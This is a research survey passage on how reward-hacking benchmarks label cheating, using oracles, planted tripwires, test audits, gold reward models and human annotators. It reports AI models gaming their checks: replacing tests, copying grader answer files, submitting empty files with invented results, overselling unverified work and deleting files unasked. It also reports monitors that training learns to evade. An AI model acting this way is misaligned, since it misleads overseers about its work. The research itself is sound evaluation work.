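In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode puzzles. The model could replace the test function with its own, a loophole that most of the SimHack runs share. The oracle runs each program against the model's tests and the genuine tests, and sorts it into one of five categories.

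| Category | Model replaces the tests | Passes its own tests | Passes the genuine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | – | Yes |
| Incorrect | No | – | No |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct, attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempted hack | Yes | No | Either |

This separates cases that the simple formula lumps together, which changes the measured hacking rate. In an earlier version of the environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training. After training with the loophole open, it replaced the tests and wrote a wrong program in about 79% of its answers, and replaced the tests but still solved the puzzle in another 14%. The hacking rate is therefore about 79% if the program must be wrong and 93% if any successful replacement counts.

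Because every answer had a label, the team could test monitors as a training intervention, reducing the model's reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor used the oracle's labels. Others used the same labels with some flipped at random to simulate monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy. The two realistic monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language-model judge, had no access to the oracle.

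The judge and the probe, which was trained on data from other settings, gave little protection, and most runs still ended in hacking. The simulated monitors at 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than the realistic monitors, even those that had been equally or more accurate before training. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of the errors. A realistic monitor errs on particular kinds of answer, and training can push the model towards those answers, whereas random errors give the model no pattern to learn.

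The 90% monitor's random errors do so little harm because hacking still earns less on average than honest work, even with the monitor wrong one time in ten. An answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes, and a flag takes the 3 away. A hack therefore earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. When hacking usually starts, the model solves about 35% of the puzzles, and Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25.

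A probe trained on hacks from this environment suppressed the hacking. But training it requires examples of the hack it is supposed to catch, so its result is a poor guide to how well a monitor would handle an unfamiliar one.

Only the coding environment has an oracle in the strict sense. Wong and colleagues also built a medical environment, in which each patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis that is right half the time. A language model decides whether the answer matches a real doctor's reply. Its decisions agreed with human judgments on 96% of 50 cases, which is good, but the labels still depend on a model's judgment. The categories are also odder than in the coding environment, because an answer that agrees with a patient's correct suggestion counts as "correct, attempted reward hacking" even if the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion. A label can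 therefore fit the definition perfectly and still be one that few doctors would accept.

### Loopholes that leave a trace

A tripwire label records whether an agent used a planted loophole, so it doesn't need a true reward. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) took existing text games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship and gave the player access to a small simulated file system containing a loophole. Each loophole has a rule that returns 1 when an action uses the loophole and 0 otherwise.

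| Planted loophole | Action that triggers the label |
|---|---|
| File containing the solution | Reading the file |
| Bug in the game's code | Making a move that exploits the bug |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | Reading the file |
| File that feeds text to the opponent | Writing to the file |

The label also gives the exact action at which the hack occurred, so finding the onset takes no extra work. *StepShield* also gets the onset by planting, but it plants the misbehavior itself, by telling a model to misbehave at a chosen step. Roth and colleagues plant only the opportunity to hack, and the player decides whether to take it.

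The study tested 12 models on 21 games, with three consecutive games per trial. A trial counts as a hack if the model hacks in any of its games, and average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These rates depend on the number of games per trial. For example, a model with an independent 10% chance of hacking in each game would hack in 27% of three-game trials.

A triggered rule shows for certain that the model took the action, but it is weaker evidence that the model cheated. Roth and colleagues concede that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and their prompts do not forbid looking around. The planted bugs have a similar problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the bug lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A weak player that loses track of the disks will trigger the rule by accident.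 This may partly explain why planted bugs have the highest average rate of the four loopholes, at 34.8%.

In reply, Roth and colleagues cite reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them. They also cite a separate experiment with ten Wordle games in a row, where a model that had read the solution file once almost always read it again. Curiosity is a good explanation for the first reading, but it does not explain the repeated readings well.

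The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses a broader set of tripwires. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave agents longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program. The system logs every command and every file the agent reads or writes. Fixed rules then search the log for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the grader, skipping required steps and reading information meant for the grader. Thaman added no deliberate exploits and copied common practice, in which grading scripts and supporting data sit beside the task files. (The standard version does contain decoy files, so the difference from planting is one of degree.)

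Thaman scores exploits and correctness separately, and two runs show why. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain ID numbers from a large log. It found the grader's answer file and copied the answers. The answer was correct, so T = 1 and the run would count as clean under the formula, but the log rules record an exploit. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented figures, which is an exploit under either definition.

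Across 13 models, all released before 2026, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To check the rules, Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three flagged runs were false alarms, and no unflagged run contained an exploit.

The second result comes from only 50 runs, too few to rule out that the rules miss many exploits. If 6% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The rules flag roughly 6.5% of runs, so in that case they would miss nearly half of all exploits. Nothing suggests that they miss this many. Thaman treats the published rates as lower bounds, partly because future models may find exploits that no rule covers.

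A tripwire misses loopholes that nobody anticipated, and Roth and colleagues warn that their method suits only games that are already free of bugs. The outcome-check formula catches any trick that leads to a wrong answer, whether or not anyone anticipated it, but misses shortcuts that still pass the hidden tests.

### Audits of hidden tests

Most software has no check as complete as Countdown's. A builder who uses hidden tests to judge correctness assumes that they accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. Recent audits of SWE-bench Verified show how risky that assumption is. This benchmark contains 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and its hidden tests come mostly from the developers' fixes. Human annotators had screened the tasks for unfair tests before the audits.

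In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that are too weak. They used language models to write extra tests for code that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong repairs, and added tests to catch any that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 repairs that the original tests had accepted. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 repairs passed without the conversion.

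*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a problem of similar size. An automated auditor overturned 26.8% of the accepted repairs by writing new tests that the developers' own repair passed and the agent's repair failed. Some of the overturned repairs may be legitimate, since a repair can differ from the developers' without being wrong.

Tests can also be too strict. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks and found that the tests reject correct repairs in at least 59.4% of those tasks. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 tasks, or about 16% of the total, are affected. Strengthening the tests can make this worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to details of the developers' repair in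 53 tasks, and had to revise or remove them before the main evaluation.

These percentages are not error rates for hacking labels, because the audits concern ordinary repairs, not cheating. But the audits show how hacking labels would err. If the hidden tests are too weak, a rigged solution can pass them and be labeled "solved". If they are too strict, an honest, correct program that passes the visible tests can fail them and be labeled "hack".

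Better tests solve only part of this problem. If a benchmark adds the missing password test to its hidden set, the 25 repairs pass the proxy but fail the true check, so the formula labels these oversights as hacks. The hidden tests now measure correctness more accurately, but they are worse at identifying cheating. To measure both well, a builder has to examine how the agent got its reward, using logs like Thaman's, or choose a task in which a wrong answer cannot pass by accident.

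### What exact labels make possible

Khalifa and colleagues explain that they wanted a task with a loophole and a true reward that is exact and easy to compute. Standard mathematics problems have no loophole, and the true reward in realistic agent tasks is hard to compute exactly. Few tasks meet both requirements, and the hacks in those that do tend to be blatant. In Countdown-Code, every hack happens in a single response and involves an edited file. A detector that catches 90% of them can recognise altered targets and rewritten tests in a small arithmetic task, but it may be useless against an agent that spreads a deception over fifty steps or an essay written to flatter its grader. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own environments, and expect hacks in deployment to be more diverse and harder to characterise consistently.

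These artificial tasks are useful because they allow experiments that would otherwise be impossible. A researcher can change one thing, hold the rest fixed and measure the effect with the same label in both conditions. Examples include removing fewer than 200 hacks from Khalifa and colleagues' data and randomly flipping labels to imitate a worse monitor. Researchers can also use the true reward to judge remedies for hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tests a training method that adds a learned reward based on demonstrations, using Countdown-Code with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations. One of its comparison models trains directly on the true reward, so it has no incentive to hack and sets a strong standard. The new method nearly matches that model's accuracy with very little hacking.

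A comparison can also tolerate some labelling error if the error affects both sides equally, but it may not. If Khalifa and colleagues had labelled hacks by looking for changes to the test file, the model that hacked after reinforcement learning alone would have been labelled honest, because it changed the target instead. Fine-tuning would then have looked like the sole cause of hacking, when it also changed how the model hacked.

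The other benefit is quantity. Each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs lasts 400 steps with 256 answers per step, and they repeat every experiment ten times. That gives about a million labelled answers per experimental condition, far more than people could read. With a label on every answer, a researcher can compute the hacking rate at each step and apply any onset rule afterwards. This makes oracle labels the natural choice for a benchmark of training onset, as long as the benchmark specifies the hack and the onset rule.

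### Rates depend on the environment

Thaman's other experiments show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate of 13.9% depends heavily on the test as well as the model. With stricter grading, less access to files and a few similar precautions, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly moved (83.2% and 82.8%). Making the honest solution harder raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%. Difficulty also matters during training. Without a monitor, all of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard puzzles ended up producing more hacks than correct answers, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones.

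Nobody chose these benchmarks' tasks to match the mix of difficulty, file access and supervision that an agent meets in real use, so their rates do not estimate how often deployed models misbehave. A rate of zero shows only that a model triggered no rule on those tasks, not that it never cheats.

Model rankings are somewhat more stable, but only among similar tasks. The order of Thaman's 13 models barely changes between the standard and hard versions. In Roth and colleagues' games, the order changes a great deal from one loophole to another. GPT-5.4 never read the solution file but exploited planted bugs in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 read the solution file in 10% of trials and its opponent's instructions in 60%.

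## Labels from a gold reward model

Most open-ended answers, such as essays and health advice, can't be checked with a hidden test, but a reward model can score them. A reward model is a language model that developers train, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to rate an answer's quality with a single number. Developers often use one as the proxy reward, and a benchmark can take its labels from a separate one, called the gold reward model. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the benchmark records that the run has gone wrong.

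### A large model in place of human raters

The method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how hard a developer can optimise a policy against an imperfect reward model before the policy's answers get worse. Measuring this with human raters would have taken a huge number of comparisons, so they used a large reward model in place of the raters.

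1. The gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, scores two answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. This produces 100,000 labelled pairs.
2. Gao and colleagues train proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs and keep the rest for testing. The proxies have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all of them are smaller than the gold model.
3. They optimise a policy against one proxy. They do this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.
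4. They score the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold and proxy scores both rise at first. Then the gold score peaks and declines while the proxy score keeps rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. A benchmark can use the gold score's peak as the reference point for when overoptimisation begins.

A gap between the two scores opens well before the peak, and noise alone can cause it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Picking answers with high proxy scores then partly picks answers with lucky noise. For normally distributed scores, Gao and colleagues show that

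expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 comes with a gold gain of 1. The gap widens as optimisation continues, but the gold score never falls. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, and a falling gold score is much better evidence. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

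### The fitted laws and their peaks

To say how much optimisation a policy has undergone, Gao and colleagues measure how far it has moved from its starting point. For each answer y that the optimised policy π writes, take the probability that π gives to y and divide it by the probability that the initial policy gives to y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

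KL = average of log(π(y) / π_init(y)) over answers y from π

The KL divergence from the initial policy is 0 for an unchanged policy. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when choosing among 1,000 answers. The scaling laws use the square root of this divergence, d = √KL, and set the initial policy's gold score to 0.

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

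R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α reflects how fast the score climbs at first and β how strongly the decline sets in. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α / (2β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so log d = α/β − 1 and

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Some invented values show how differently the two peaks respond to a small change in β.

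| With α = 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: KL at the peak | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning: KL at the peak | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning: gold score at the peak | 1.79 | 1.36 |

In reinforcement learning, the onset depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so a modest change in the fit moves it a long way. The shift is proportionally smaller in training steps than in KL. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is roughly proportional to the steps. If the peak falls at step 1,000 with β = 0.4, it falls at about step 610 with β = 0.5.

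The top of the curve is also flat. With β = 0.4, the gold score stays within 5% of its maximum as KL rises from about 10 to about 36, between about steps 700 and 1,330. Noise of a few per cent in the gold scores could put the highest measurement almost anywhere in that range. A benchmark that uses the gold peak to date onset should therefore publish an interval, as CHERRL does.

Gao and colleagues put the best-of-n law through a demanding test. They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 before measuring them. They think the reinforcement learning law probably fails near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They also found that one value of α fitted every proxy size in reinforcement learning, while β shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy gives a later peak. The size of the policy mattered much less, as policies with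 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

However, reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL values can't be compared directly between the two methods. An onset at a KL of 7 corresponds to a different amount of improvement in each.

The form of both laws guarantees a single peak when β is positive. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this peak the hacking threshold and ask when it exists. They argue that under best-of-n the true reward has at most one turning point. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall from the start. Only in the second case is there a peak for a benchmark to locate. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If the true reward rises, falls and rises again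 as the proxy score increases, its average under best-of-n can have two turning points, and the benchmark would need a rule for choosing between them.

### Human intent and shared errors

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold label is exact because they define the truth as the gold model's output. They train the proxies to predict that output, so a fall in the gold score is by definition a fall in what they set out to measure. Problems arise when a benchmark treats the gold score as a measure of what people want.

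Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and human intent. One of their examples is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model trained on feedback from the same raters would presumably also give the fake grasp a high score.

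They also warn that the results may not carry over to real raters because reward models' errors are substantially correlated. Reward models often learn from similar text and preference data, so they can develop the same biases. If raters tended to choose longer answers, for instance, both the proxy and the gold model may score longer answers higher even when they are no better.

The recorded onset depends on how the shared error changes during the run. The gold score is true quality plus an error, G = Q + b, so at its peak the slopes of Q and b add up to zero. If the error is constant, the gold score peaks exactly when quality does. But if the error grows as the policy learns to exploit it, the gold score is still rising when quality starts to fall, so the recorded onset is late.

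The invented numbers above show by how much. Suppose true quality follows the reinforcement learning law with α = 1 and β = 0.5, so it peaks at a KL of 7.4. The term that drags it down is 0.5 × d log d. A gold model that overlooks just a fifth of that damage has β = 0.4, and its score peaks at a KL of 20.1. By then true quality has already dropped about 18% from its best. A gold model that overlooks all of the damage gives a score that rises forever, so the run gets no onset and the benchmark records it as clean. (Errors can also run the other way. A gold model that marks down some harmless change in style would date the onset too early.)

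A larger gold model doesn't necessarily avoid this, because it also has to score unfamiliar answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted a policy's answers by whether they contained words that were very unlikely given the proxy's training data, then paired each answer with one from the initial policy. The proxy and the gold model preferred the same answer in 72% to 76% of pairs when the policy's answer had no such words, but in only 58% to 62% when it did.

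Dai and colleagues count every disagreement between the proxy and the gold model as the proxy's mistake, which is right if the gold model is correct by definition. But their gold model was also trained on a limited set of preferences, about 57,000 pairs, and unusual answers may be as unlike its training data as they are unlike the proxy's. Some of the disagreements could be the gold model's mistakes, and some of the agreements could be mistakes that both models make.

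Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect that their scaling laws may break down for models that can. An agent that searches for the grader's answer file, as o3 did in Thaman's benchmark, is closer to such a model than anything they trained.

### Second opinions on the gold score

Researchers have most often used gold models to test remedies for overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set-up with openly available models. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters and learned from human preferences. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the proxies' training labels, because human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time.

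As a remedy, they trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The policy optimised either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline with either version, even with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, both versions also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline.

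This is a good result against that gold model, but it probably overstates somewhat how well the remedy works. The labels are flipped at random, whereas people tend to err in the same direction on the same kinds of answer. Comparing five proxies trained on the same data can expose only the errors on which they differ, and the gold model cannot reveal an error that it shares with all five. Dai and colleagues warn that every member of an ensemble may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers. They tested ensembles with reinforcement learning and a different gold model, and the problem persisted.

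One way to check a gold model is to compare its scores with another judge's. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained policies directly on a gold model's choices, so a policy could learn to exploit the gold model. They therefore also evaluated the policies with GPT-4, and counted a policy as hacked if its gold score improved while its GPT-4 evaluation got worse.

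Their results show that the choice of judge can matter even without an obvious hack. They compared three ways of spreading a labelling budget over three rounds of training. An even spread did best when the gold model was the judge, beating GPT-4's own answers 19.6% of the time, against 19.4% for a budget that shrank each round. The shrinking budget did best when GPT-4 was the judge, with 13.5% against 13.1%. These differences are too small to settle which budget is better, but a benchmark that used only one of the judges would still have ranked one budget first.

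Dai and colleagues used no gold model. They trained a proxy on an existing preference dataset, optimised a policy against it, and had GPT-4o compare saved versions of the policy in place of human raters. The proxy score rose throughout, but the policy's win rate against its starting version, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 51% after 79 training steps to 47% after 158.

The pattern matches the synthetic experiments, but the evidence is weak. A win rate of 51% barely differs from a tie, so the initial rise may not be real, and even the later decline is small. GPT-4o is also a model and may share some of the proxy's biases. The test makes it more plausible that the rise and fall isn't just a product of the synthetic set-up, but it doesn't show that human judges would find the same pattern.

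### Model judges in the gold role

By 2026, researchers often used a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions as the gold reward model. CHERRL's clean judge works this way, although it runs on the same model as the biased judge. A stronger design uses judges from different developers, in the hope that their errors differ.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used three such judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026): GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. During training, a single language model called the verifier checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Some runs used a weak verifier (GPT-4o mini) and others a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The three judges graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but only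 for evaluation.

Every 25 training iterations, the team listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three judges reject, weighted by importance:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the judges unanimously reject four, the rate is 40%. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

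Part of the rise could occur because a policy that has stopped improving earns few genuine new credits, while the verifier's ordinary mistakes keep producing false ones, so the share of false credits goes up. A separate test suggests that the weak verifier also harmed the policy. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The panel's score for that run peaked at step 250, while the verifier's score was highest at the end of training. The declines on HealthBench and in the panel's score therefore began within about 50 steps of each other, although both measures depend on language models reading rubrics.

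Mahmoud and colleagues also use the panel's peak as a reference onset for a detector that needs no judge. The detector measures how much less probability the policy assigns to a set of good answers without the rubric than with it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, and stops shrinking when learning stalls. In every run, the detector's signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

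#### How far the panel agrees with people

Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. They compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments in each field. They scored each judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The individual judges and the panel's unanimous rejections both scored around 80.

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, also scored around 80 against the experts, so the panel's members were no more accurate than a model whose errors they were supposed to expose. This comparison gives little reason to side with the panel when it rejects credit given by GPT-OSS-120B, though the panel is more likely to be right when it rejects credit given by GPT-4o mini, which scored about 75.

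The judges also agree with each other much more than with the experts. Each one matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. This figure isn't directly comparable with the expert agreement figure because it uses a different measure on different answers, but the pattern is what one would expect if the three judges share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule this out. They describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it requires a unanimous rejection. Requiring unanimity protects against one judge's unusual readings, but if all three read a criterion too strictly, the rate could be too high.

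The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these rubrics. The comparison therefore gives no direct evidence of how accurately the judges grade the answers that matter most here, which come from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to raise a grader's scores.

#### Same judges, opposite labels

A gold label depends on the judge's instructions as well as on which model is the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they rated overall quality without a rubric.

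On a seven-point scale, the rubric-free judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain the conflict. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% covered errors and other things to avoid. A policy can therefore score well by writing long answers that mention everything, including things that are false.

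The rubric-free verdict is also biased. The researchers told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but the researchers chose it, and it penalizes the very kind of answer that the trained model had learned to write.

A benchmark has to pick one of these gold labels. This run looks like steady progress under the rubric-based score, but the trained policy has a lower rubric-free score than the policy it started from, so the run is reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Better judges would not resolve the conflict, because it comes from the judges' instructions about what to score highly.

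#### A quality signal outside the training loop

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make less use of the gold judge's exact scores. To counter reward hacking, they leave out a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. To test whether this works, they need a quality signal independent of the training judge and training rubrics.

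Every 20 steps, the policy answers questions from an outside benchmark. Both the training judge, GPT-4o mini, and the gold model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The gold model is stronger, comes from a different developer and costs 20 times as much per token. In the medical run without dropout, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

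Yang, Guo and colleagues base their conclusion on the curves moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap, since one judge may simply be stricter. A fixed bias shifts a whole curve up or down but cannot bend it. They acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could still produce a false decline, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run every answer hit the length limit. A false decline is therefore unlikely, because a person could see the problem by reading the same answers.

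Quality could have started to fall before step 240. The gold judge also grades by a rubric, although not the one used in training, so it may be slow to penalise padding or errors that no criterion covers.

The signal is more convincing for comparing two training methods. With about half of the criteria dropped, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. The two methods' peak scores were much closer, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. If the gold judge has blind spots, they probably affect both methods, though not necessarily equally. The medical difference is also small for a comparison with one run per method.

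### Divergence from a named model

The main advantage of gold labels is that they take little computing time to produce. Coste and colleagues spent about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips to generate 12.5 million answers and score each with both the proxy and the gold model. That is about a fifth of a second per answer, which no team of human raters could match. A small gold reward model can therefore score a sample from every training step. A frontier model used as a judge costs more to run, so *Rubric Dropout* uses one only every 20 steps, but a team that saves the answers can score the skipped steps later.

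These labels can show that a score diverged from a named reference. For example, in the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising after about step 240 while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell on the same questions. The benchmark needs to state the judge's version, its instructions, any rubric and the rule for combining several judges, since changing any of these can change when the divergence starts or reverse the label. It should also save the judge's scores, because a commercial model may be withdrawn.

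The stronger claim, that the answers became worse for users, needs evidence from people. As a modest check, experts could do a blind comparison of answers from the gold peak with answers from well before and well after it. If they prefer the earliest answers, the gold onset is too late, and if they prefer the latest, it is too early.

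## Labels from human annotators

Many benchmarks take their labels directly from people, and experts can also check a gold reward model by comparing answers themselves. A person can interpret a transcript that no rule covers. However, the label also depends on the written definition, who the annotators are, what they see and how they settle disagreements, and changing any one of these can change a label from "hack" to "clean".

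### The written definition

Ning and colleagues had the annotators of their benchmark, MisActBench, judge one action at a time using a checklist based on the paper's definition of a misaligned action. In one constructed run, the user asks for a video's subtitles as a separate file. The agent extracts them, checks the file and then deletes the original video. The deletion is misaligned because the user never asked for it, even though the agent completed the task.

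Under the guideline, annotators should also prefer "aligned" in doubtful cases, when an action could plausibly support the user's goal. If the parcel agent changes the expected price from 14.50 to 19.00 and remarks that the test looks out of date, an annotator who finds this plausible should label the change "aligned". This default avoids penalising ordinary exploration, but it also means that some real misbehaviour is labelled "aligned", and a detector's correct flag on it is counted as a false positive.

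Definitions also differ on whether inefficient work counts as misbehavior. MisActBench treats an inefficient action as aligned if it is a genuine attempt. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a benchmark of coding transcripts whose list of 54 hacks includes writing a slow algorithm when the task requires a fast one and a fast one is achievable. This category covers "deliberately inefficient" solutions, so an annotator has to infer from the transcript whether the agent was careless or gaming the task.

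In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks. An agent that gives the right answer from memory fails, because the definition of completion requires it to obtain or verify the answer through the environment.

A definition also needs a rule for claims that an agent later takes back. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, judges each session at its worst point. If the parcel agent announces that every heavy parcel now has the right price, then admits three messages later that it tested only one, the session still counts as overselling. Someone who judged only the final state would call it clean. (A language model applies this rubric, but human annotators need the same rule.)

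### Annotators and their evidence

The annotators for *OSReward* were six computer science graduate students, who tried out the applications before labelling. Three experienced researchers reviewed the difficult cases. TRACE used three software engineers with at least two years in industry. Annotators without relevant background cannot spot some hacks. TRACE's highest difficulty rating is for hacks that take more than an hour to find or require expertise that the annotator lacks.

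Qualified annotators may still judge borderline cases differently. Calibration items, which are practice transcripts with agreed answers, can reduce these differences, and borderline transcripts are the most useful. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes a borderline case as a worked example. An agent repaired a missing menu link and ran several real checks. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agreed answer is that this is overselling, but a tough call and not severe. If the agreed answer were the opposite, annotators would probably pass many similar claims.

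The evidence shown to annotators can affect their labels as much as the definition does. Suppose the parcel agent has added a line of code that returns 14.50 if a parcel weighs exactly 25 kilograms.

| What the annotator has | What the annotator finds | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | "All tests pass" | Clean |
| Finished program, to run but not read | A 40-kilogram parcel still costs too much | Honest mistake or hack |
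| Full transcript | The line written for one weight | Hack |
| Transcript and reasoning | A remark that the test checks only one weight | Deliberate hack |

MisActBench's annotators saw the task, the history, the proposed action and a screenshot taken just after the action. Detectors don't get that screenshot, because they have to decide before the action happens. If a button marked "Continue" turns out to install unwanted software, the annotators can see the result but a detector can't. The label may be correct, but a detector that disagrees with it hasn't necessarily shown poor judgement.

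It is harder to decide whether annotators should see the reward. They can use implausibly good scores to decide where to look, but seeing scores could make them less careful with hacks that earn ordinary ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used anomalous scores to find some of the hacks in its *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts. In one transcript, the agent had to make a training script run faster while still training the model. It skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model.

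### Three opinions and one label

MisActBench contains 558 runs and 2,264 labelled actions. One experienced annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space. Three others then labelled every remaining action independently, and each action got the majority label. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84), and most disagreements were about how serious a harm was.

Exactly 1,000 of the actions are misaligned, a far higher share than an ordinary user would encounter. Ning and colleagues kept attacked runs only if the attack had succeeded, and they inserted harmful actions into other runs to get enough examples.

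*OSReward* also used three independent annotators, each of whom had to write down the reasons for a verdict. The three agreed on 75% of 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together, rather than settling the disagreements by vote. The review removed 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that cause harm without any outside attack, used a stricter rule. Three annotators accepted or rejected each of 1,147 constructed transcripts, and only the 685 that all three accepted could enter the main dataset. The annotators split on 331 others.

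Suppose two annotators call a transcript clean, while a third has noticed a suspicious line of code and calls it a hack.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Clean |
| Senior review | Hack, if the reviewers accept the third annotator's reason |
| Unanimous cases only | The transcript leaves the benchmark |

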